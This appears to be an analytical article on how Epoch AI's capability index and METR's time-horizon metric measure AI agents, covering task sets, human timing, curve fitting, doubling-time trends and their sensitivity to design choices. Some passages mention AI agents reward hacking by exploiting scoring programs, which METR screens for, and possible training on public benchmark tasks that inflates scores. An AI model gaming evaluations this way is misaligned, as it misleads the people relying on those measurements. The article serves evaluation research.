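The ECI gives each model a single capability score, much like an IQ score for a person. Ho and colleagues knew this was a simplification and checked how well it worked. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81, so one number per model accounts for most of the differences between models on these benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average was 0.71.

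The errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues report that Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found two main ways in which scores vary. The more important one was close to general capability. He called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

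A 2026 reanalysis scored each model on four abilities instead of one: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and the simple question answering of older tests. This version was much better at predicting scores left out of the fit. But the analysts had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, and repeated runs produced different sets of four abilities until they added assumptions, such as that a new model is usually better than its predecessor. The test-takers also included people. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence against putting people and AI on one scale than against ranking AI models on one.

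If capability has several dimensions, the overall number depends on which tests go into it. Adding hard programming benchmarks would raise Claude models relative to Gemini models, and adding vision tests would do the reverse. The number also depends on how the tests are divided, because the index treats each benchmark as a single item. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions. Epoch AI's own test, FrontierMath, appears in the index twice, once for Tiers 1 to 3 and once for Tier 4, although there is a good reason to separate these parts because they differ in difficulty.

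Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria are sensible but leave much to Epoch's judgement, and nobody can work out from the data how much mathematics should count relative to programming. Since the code is public, anyone who disagrees can fit the index to a different set of tests.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The separate indices answer much of the objection because readers can see where a model is strong, but each index is based on fewer tests, and a model can receive a score with useful results on only two benchmarks.

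The choice of tests then matters even more. Lewis lists four tests in the mathematics subset that Epoch AI used to check for the 2024 acceleration: MATH Level 5, the mock AIME and the two parts of FrontierMath. The best models have nearly saturated the first two, so most of the measured difference between these models now comes from FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built.

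## METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is expressed in minutes or hours of human work, while an ECI point means little outside Epoch AI's index. The time horizon is therefore easier to understand than an ECI of 155, but also easier to misread.

METR chose to measure tasks by length because agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a task but to struggle with stringing many steps together, as it wrote when it introduced the measure in March 2025. If that is right, longer tasks should be harder in a fairly regular way, and in METR's data they were. The logarithm of the time humans needed for a task accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks.

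### Tasks, people and runs

METR's original task set, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 tasks from SWAA (software atomic actions) take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The 97 tasks from HCAST cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take between one minute and about 30 hours. The other seven tasks are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench that take eight hours each.

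One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, and write a program that does the conversion. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip.

Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A program scores every task. If a task allows partial scores, METR sets a threshold for success.

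For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and on HCAST it paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. METR employees did the SWAA tasks. The human baselines for the 2025 paper came from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

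METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point, so METR counts each as eight hours and requires an agent to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks for which they had no usable human time.

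Next, METR runs the agents. Its web page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the current procedure. METR first tries the model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with a limit on tokens and time. In the 2025 paper, it used about eight runs per task.

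METR then looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores, so the published number depends on a good deal of human judgement as well as on the scoring programs. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

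### From success rates to a horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The formula is:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β for each model. The method resembles item response theory, except that it bases each task's difficulty on human completion times instead of the models' results.

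With logarithms to base 2, log2 h − log2 t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6:

p = σ(0.6 × (log2 60 − log2 t))

A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives σ(−1.2), or 23%. The table also shows a successor with twice the horizon.

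| Human time for the task | Chance of success, 60-minute horizon | Chance of success, 120-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 14% |

Doubling the horizon therefore makes less difference on any particular task than the word "doubling" suggests. The successor still fails one-hour tasks about a third of the time.

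The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%. In the example it is 2.3 doublings below an hour, or about 12 minutes. In METR's real data, 80% horizons were also roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Both horizons are read from the same curve. One of the 2025 paper's main authors explained in a note for METR on the method's limitations that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit short and long tasks independently. If a model solves more of the hardest tasks, the curve gets flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

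Many employers would care more about 99% reliability. The formula gives the model in the example a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. According to the note, measuring them would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate reflects differences between tasks more than chance variation between attempts at the same task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another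 third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running a failed task again would often not have helped.

### The March 2025 result

For the 2025 paper, METR measured 13 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. The line gave a doubling time of 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days.

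METR began with a much shorter series of nine models from 2023 and 2024, tested only on HCAST and RE-Bench. These gave a doubling time of about six months, with very wide margins of error, while the 2024 models alone gave about three months. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so they had no measurable horizon on HCAST or RE-Bench, and METR built the SWAA tasks to extend the series backwards. Without SWAA, the 2023–2025 data gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. The data already showed signs that growth had sped up in 2024, but METR could not easily distinguish them from noise.

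METR was more confident in the doubling time than in any single model's horizon. All the models face the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to suit AI, every horizon is longer but the doubling time hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalysed the human times, also found that the doubling time was robust and individual horizons much less so.

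METR read samples of failed runs to learn why the horizons had grown longer. In 12 of 31 failures, an agent using a 2023 version of GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in two of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, though these came from harder tasks. The improvement in recovering from mistakes fits METR's reason for measuring task length, since a longer task offers more opportunities to go wrong.

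### Why the tasks ran out

The time horizon has no upper limit, but any set of tasks can measure it only up to a point. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. By the end of 2025, METR had too few such tasks.

METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, TH1.1, in January. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old task descriptions were confusing, some scoring programs had errors, and some tasks were easy to cheat on. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, the framework that Epoch AI uses.

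| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models with an estimate, January 2026 | 33 | 14 |

The additional long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

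METR more than doubled the number of long tasks but had measured human completion times for one fewer than before, so it estimated the lengths of the other 26. Timing people on long tasks is very expensive. Three attempts at each of 30 two-week tasks, at 80 hours per attempt, would take 7,200 hours, almost three times as long as all the human attempts behind the original paper. If METR consistently overestimates or underestimates the lengths of long tasks, it will misjudge how fast the latest models are improving, because those tasks largely determine the models' horizons.

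Within a few weeks, the larger set was too easy to measure the strongest models well. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and wrote that it had become really hard to tell capability levels apart in that range. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, also described the new set as nearly saturated.

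On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To see roughly why, suppose that all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours and that β was 0.6. A model with a 16-hour horizon should then pass about 20 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 24. But chance in the selection of tasks can easily change the result by two or three, so METR could miss a full doubling, which is more than four months of progress at the TH1.1 rate.

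A model that passed every task would be even harder to measure. With no failures to show where success falls to 50%, almost any sufficiently long horizon would fit the results, and METR would know only that the tasks were too easy for the model. A benchmark that reports percentages would show this as a score near 100%, but the time-horizon chart shows it as a very wide interval, which the many people who repost the chart or quote the central estimate can easily overlook.

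### The November 2026 update

METR responded to this problem with its next task set, TH2, and published the results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. They also warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

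At a doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Growth is about 5.5-fold a year at the slow end of the interval and more than 50-fold at the fast end. Even the slow end is well above the 3.3-fold annual growth that a seven-month doubling time implies, so the update strengthens the case that progress is faster than the original trend. It does not show that progress has sped up again since January, because the TH1.1 estimate for models since 2023, a doubling every 131 days (4.3 months), lies inside the new interval.

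The new tasks are much longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so TH2 extends the scale but does not remove the uncertainty that METR had acknowledged in TH1.1.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the technology publication The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure is plausible. Growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September would be 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. This is only a rough check, since the 12-hour estimate comes from TH1.1 and was very uncertain.

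Kinniment and colleagues introduced a capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. Indices such as the ECI can place models on a scale without timing people on tasks, which is useful once a single human attempt takes weeks. However, an index lacks the familiar unit that made the time horizon popular.

The update includes tasks that depend on judgement and do not give the model fast feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and, Newsroom America reports, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

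METR's staff were setting the standard for their own profession, as in Epoch AI's test of models on its own employees' work. A result of zero useful designs also gives little indication of how close the models came. The comparison with humans on philosophical arguments is more informative because it gives the models' scores a reference point.

Progress on such tasks is likely to be slower. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each attempt and the model learns from the result. Choosing a research direction is harder to teach this way, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI forecasts, welcomed METR's more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended work.

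### Clean tasks and messy work

The judgement tasks respond to an old objection that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks exaggerates what AI can do in a real job. METR had studied this problem in the 2025 paper by scoring each HCAST and RE-Bench task for "messiness". A task got one point for each of 16 features it had, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

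Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. If the relationship stayed linear, going from 3.2 to 9 would lower a model's success rate by 47 percentage points, from 50% to 3%. This crude extrapolation goes beyond any task METR tested, but it shows how far a one-hour horizon on the test might be from one hour of ordinary research.

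METR replied that success rates on the messier half of its tasks were lower but rose about as fast as on the cleaner half. On tasks shorter than an hour, both improved by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023. If this holds for real work, messiness delays the date at which AI reaches a given level but does not change the doubling time. The argument is reasonable for moderately messy tasks, but METR had no very messy ones and conceded that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

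METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. The maintainers' rejections of SWE-bench fixes showed the same problem. Developers can also imitate in training any task that METR can score with a program. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which the note on limitations describes as hard.

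### Whose hours count

The human times come from people who were new to the task. An employee who knows a project can be much faster. When METR gave contractors problems from its own software, they took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did as well as their horizons predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times.

The choice of reference group therefore greatly affects the level of the time horizon. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 is 4.2, so at the original doubling rate, a horizon measured in maintainers' hours would be 16 to 29 months behind one measured in contractors' hours. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

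METR's treatment of failed human attempts has the opposite effect, making the models' horizons shorter. METR leaves these attempts out when it estimates a task's length, and nearly half of the baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench were failures. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than six hours, so omitting the attempt makes the task look shorter. METR left the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. That is much less than the gap between contractors and maintainers, so the two effects are unlikely to cancel out.

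### Software and everything else

The time horizons on METR's main chart apply to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work, METR found horizons of similar length in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. METR found that horizons grew roughly exponentially in other domains too. METR's note on the limitations of time horizons puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

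Even in software, longer tasks are not always harder for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. The price should be a fair indication of the hours a job needs, and the note's author did not know why there was no correlation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks in METR's own data were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

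People who share the chart usually leave out most of these conditions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR says in its list of common questions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because the tasks need little context, come from a few fields and have clear measures of success. It adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. A better agent may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

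Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing projected METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's performance on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. The projected horizons are estimates converted from the ECI, so part of the difference may come from the conversion. Even if the ratios are right, the gap is no larger than the one METR had reported between software and visual computer tasks.

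Naam's claim about growth is a more serious challenge. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR argues that messiness, context and domain change the level of the horizon but leave its doubling time roughly intact. Slower growth on real work would undermine that defence, but four months is only about one doubling, which is too short to establish a different trend. Naam also discusses an objection about impossible tasks, which matter especially at 80% reliability. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

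Better data would not settle what a time horizon of months or years means. Most projects of that length involve other people, while METR's tasks before TH2 were all self-contained. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. According to the note, the measure did not define which, because none of the tasks involved a continuing exchange with a person.

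## How far METR's trend depends on its design choices

METR chose the tasks behind its time horizon, the people used to time them, the curve that turns passes and failures into a horizon, and the models included in the trend. Other reasonable choices would have given different numbers, and METR and several outsiders have calculated many of them. The slope of the trend line, and so the doubling time, changes only if a choice affects newer and older models differently.

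The horizon must double 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement with TH1.1, to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That would take 24 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, but 12 at the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026. If the faster rate is right but every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the effect that ErnestScribbler calculated for a large systematic error in the human times, the horizons are off by 1.2 doublings. The date of reaching 167 hours would then move by only about four months.

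### The task set and the starting year

METR replaced its TH1 task set with TH1.1 in January 2026 and ran some of the same models on both, which directly tested how much the tasks matter. METR published both estimates for seven models, and six of the new estimates were within the old 95% intervals. But the estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

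Growth looks faster on TH1.1 than on TH1. On TH1, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, which is 4.7 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. On TH1.1, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months.

METR also fitted trends to all the leading models from three different starting years:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
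|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The unchanged figure for the whole period is limited evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. Both fits use the same old estimates for those three models, and those estimates determine the early end of the line.

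The choice of starting year affects the trend more than the choice of tasks. On TH1.1, growth from 16 to 167 hours would take 22 months at the rate since 2019, 15 months at the rate since 2023 and 10 months at the rate since 2024. Using TH1 instead would add less than four months to the 15-month figure. Statistics alone can't show which period is the best guide to the future. Forecasters will prefer a late start if they think reasoning models permanently raised the pace, and an early one if they think the boost was temporary. METR published all three rates but gave no interval for the rate since 2024, which is based on the fewest models.

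METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If adding more tasks from HCAST, which already supplied most of TH1, can shorten the recent doubling time by a fifth, tasks from a different builder might change it more.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, which could have affected the comparison. To check, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the TH1.1 tasks, changing the software shifted the horizons of the three models METR tested by no more than a few minutes. METR concluded that the software accounted for a fairly small share of the revision.

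Reporting only messy tasks would have been a bigger change. Transformer pointed out that no model in the 2025 paper had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of METR's longer tasks, and argued that METR should have made this its main result. The published horizons would have been much shorter, but the effect on the doubling time is harder to predict, since METR found that success rates rose about as fast on both halves.

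To look beyond its own tasks, METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks from several fields in July 2025. It found a median doubling time of about four months, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months. A roughly tenfold increase in time horizon (3.4 doublings) would take about eight months at the fastest rate and nearly five years at the slowest. The results suggest that exponential growth is not limited to METR's tasks, but they give little support to any single rate.

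Nathan Witkin, who wrote Transformer's critique of the graph, doubted that the other benchmarks were independent evidence. Many of their human completion times are guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. He is right that these problems could push every trend in the same direction. But they would not explain why the rates differ by a factor of nearly seven, which suggests that the field and the choice of tasks also matter a good deal.

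### A few tasks near the frontier

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note Alexander Barry wrote for METR in March 2026, examines the other choices. Barry thought the selection of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, and that it could often make a single model's estimate too high or too low by a factor of two. METR's published intervals include this uncertainty, which is greatest for the best models because few tasks are hard enough to test them.

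In 2025, the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, a range in which TH1 had only 14 tasks, or about seven per doubling. If solving seven more tasks doubled a model's horizon, each additional success would raise it by about 10%, equal to a month's progress at the original rate.

METR's estimate of a model's horizon can depend on a handful of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. Its failure on every task between two and four hours lowered the estimate, but there were only six tasks in that range, most of them apparently cybersecurity contests. With six different tasks, the estimate could easily have been well over an hour. METR has also published short descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so a developer could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on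 similar ones, deliberately or not.

Running each task about eight times helps less with this problem than one might expect. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either passed every time or failed every time. They would have expected this in about 60% of sets if the runs had been independent, as METR's calculation assumes. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and METR would learn much more by adding new tasks.

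By February 2026, the problem had shifted to the longest tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress even at the 3.6-month doubling time. According to Cotra, METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Those counts show that the model could do some very long tasks, but not the task length at which it would start to fail half the time.

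A handful of tasks had a large effect on the estimate for Opus 4.6. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main reason is that Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on four of the RE-Bench tasks, including one where the success rate went from zero to 100%.

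A jump like that on public tasks could mean that the model had seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks that involve optimising a program, which is what RE-Bench mostly tests. Barry therefore suspected that the drop mainly reflected the noise in an estimate based on so few tasks. That seems likely, although a reader who trusted only private tests could defend the lower figure.

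### The shape of the curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR mistakenly penalised steep curves when fitting a logistic curve to each model's results, which made every curve slightly too flat. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models, so the mistake had exaggerated both the horizons and their growth. Even a 20% cut removes only about 0.3 of the roughly eight doublings since GPT-4, which would lengthen the doubling time over that period by about 4%.

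The correct calculation can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Logistic curves imply that a strong model should almost never fail a very easy task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures requires flattening the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

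Barry then tried about a dozen other ways to draw the curve. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, while others assumed only that success falls as tasks get longer. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates generally changed less for models further from the edge of the task set.

He also checked how well each method predicted a model's results on groups of similar tasks that he had left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted them best. METR's published method estimates the steepness separately for each model, which apparently adds more noise than information. With a shared steepness, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 8 hours and 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. METR therefore has a good reason to prefer the lower number, at least for Opus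 4.6, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

In January 2026, METR accepted that a more flexible curve, called a spline, would be better. A spline is made of pieces that join smoothly, so it can bend in one place without changing everywhere else. METR said it had not used one partly because it wanted its methods to be easy to understand, and partly because the 80% horizon had begun as an afterthought.

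METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In October, Nguyen and Fithian relaxed that assumption by using splines, with 228 tasks and 26 models, to let the data determine the relationship. They found the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes this way. To check that it was not an accident of the fit, they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the calculation. Both versions of their method were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures.

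The improvement came largely from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals, but the methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models. The correction therefore mainly affects the middle of the trend. A small gain in ability could take a model across the whole flat stretch and raise its horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

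Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. They suggested that METR's chart might inadvertently measure general ability on its tasks rather than exactly the task length shown on its axis. If so, the steady trend is real but the hours are approximate. Nobody knows how accurate the hours will be for tasks longer than 30 hours, where the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten again or become steeper.

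The choice of curve for the trend matters even more for forecasts. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four reasonable models of progress fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well but produced very different forecasts. The interval around a doubling time doesn't include this uncertainty, because it assumes that the trend is a straight line on the chart and will remain one.

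Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, whereas Barry's alternatives mostly made them longer. METR's 80% figures deserve little weight while careful analyses of the same data disagree about the direction of the error. In Moss's analysis, however, the tenfold correction shifts forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon by no more than about a year.

### Whether the method produces the straight line

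Some critics suspect that METR's method would turn almost any history of improvement into exponential growth. The lengths of METR's tasks are spread out on a logarithmic scale, so if each new model solves a few more tasks than the last, the time horizon grows by a roughly constant factor. One critic recovered METR's trend using only each model's average score and a fixed steepness for the fitted curve.

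That result shows the time horizon contains little information beyond the average score and the lengths of the tasks. This is a fair objection to treating the time horizon and the average score as separate evidence of progress. But METR's curve contains no information about release dates. The trend line would have gone flat if the models of 2025 had solved no more tasks than those of 2024, and it would have bent upwards if they had solved many more.

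METR's trend does not depend on the logistic curve either. Any curve that falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero will cross 50% near the middle of the fall. One METR researcher replaced the logistic with a crude straight line and still found exponential growth, and Barry's alternatives changed the newest horizons by a third at most. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that, on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, a logistic curve and an exponential decay produced closely matching rankings of models and horizons of a similar size.

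The logarithmic scale is harder to defend. On this scale, going from one minute to two counts as just as big a step as going from one hour to two. If those steps are not equal gains in ability, exponential growth in hours need not mean steady growth in ability. Lewis raised the same objection to the ECI.

METR's data only partly support using the logarithm of human time. Human time predicts success well over the full range of tasks, but much of this predictive power comes from the very short SWAA tasks. Without them, the slope of success rates against the logarithm of human time barely changes, but the R² falls from 0.83 to about 0.5. The relationship can be weaker still on other kinds of task, such as questions about videos, where METR found little correlation between human time and success.

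### Human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it comes from a few people or from a researcher's estimate. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in November 2026 with that uncertainty included. The models' intervals became 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The factor of 2.3 is the systematic error that would arise if METR had happened to hire people who were consistently faster or slower than the people it wanted to represent, by as much as one person typically differs from another. This error would move all the horizons together and leave the slope unchanged.

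ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would change the slope of METR's trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than if the people who timed the easy tasks had done them. For example, the tasks METR rated at eight hours might take 16 hours for the people who timed the easy tasks. If the one-minute ratings are correct and the error grows steadily in between, progress from one minute to the top of that range would take 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler did the rest of the reanalysis with METR's published data, but testing for this bias requires data that only METR could supply, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for it.

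Random errors in the human completion times can also change the slope. Barry calculated that 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. For most of the longest tasks, the researchers' estimates are the only times available.

Such errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest listed times. That group can include a six-hour task that someone estimated at 15 hours and leave out a 15-hour task that someone estimated at six. Its tasks are therefore likely to be shorter than listed, which makes the best models' horizons too long.

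To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to task lengths with no errors. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 barely changed. The method is rough, and Barry could not exclude any reduction between zero and 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, cut the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

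The next table compares the effects on Opus 4.6. The last column gives a rough average doubling time from the original GPT-4 (March 2023) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The calculation keeps GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, although some of these changes would move it slightly.

| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Average doubling time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 4.6 months |
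| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9 hours | 4.8 months |
| Same steepness for every model | 8 hours 20 minutes | 4.9 months |
| Errors in task lengths removed | 7 hours 38 minutes | 5.0 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 5.0 months |
| Private tasks only, errors removed | 5 hours 20 minutes | 5.4 months |

Even the largest correction, which more than halves the horizon, lengthens the doubling time by less than a fifth. The corrections in the table all lower the horizon, so the 12-hour estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Barry did not account for people who failed to finish a task, and counting those failures would offset some of the reduction.

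METR's 50% threshold is a convention, and people often fail METR's long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different measure, the longest task at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. On this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

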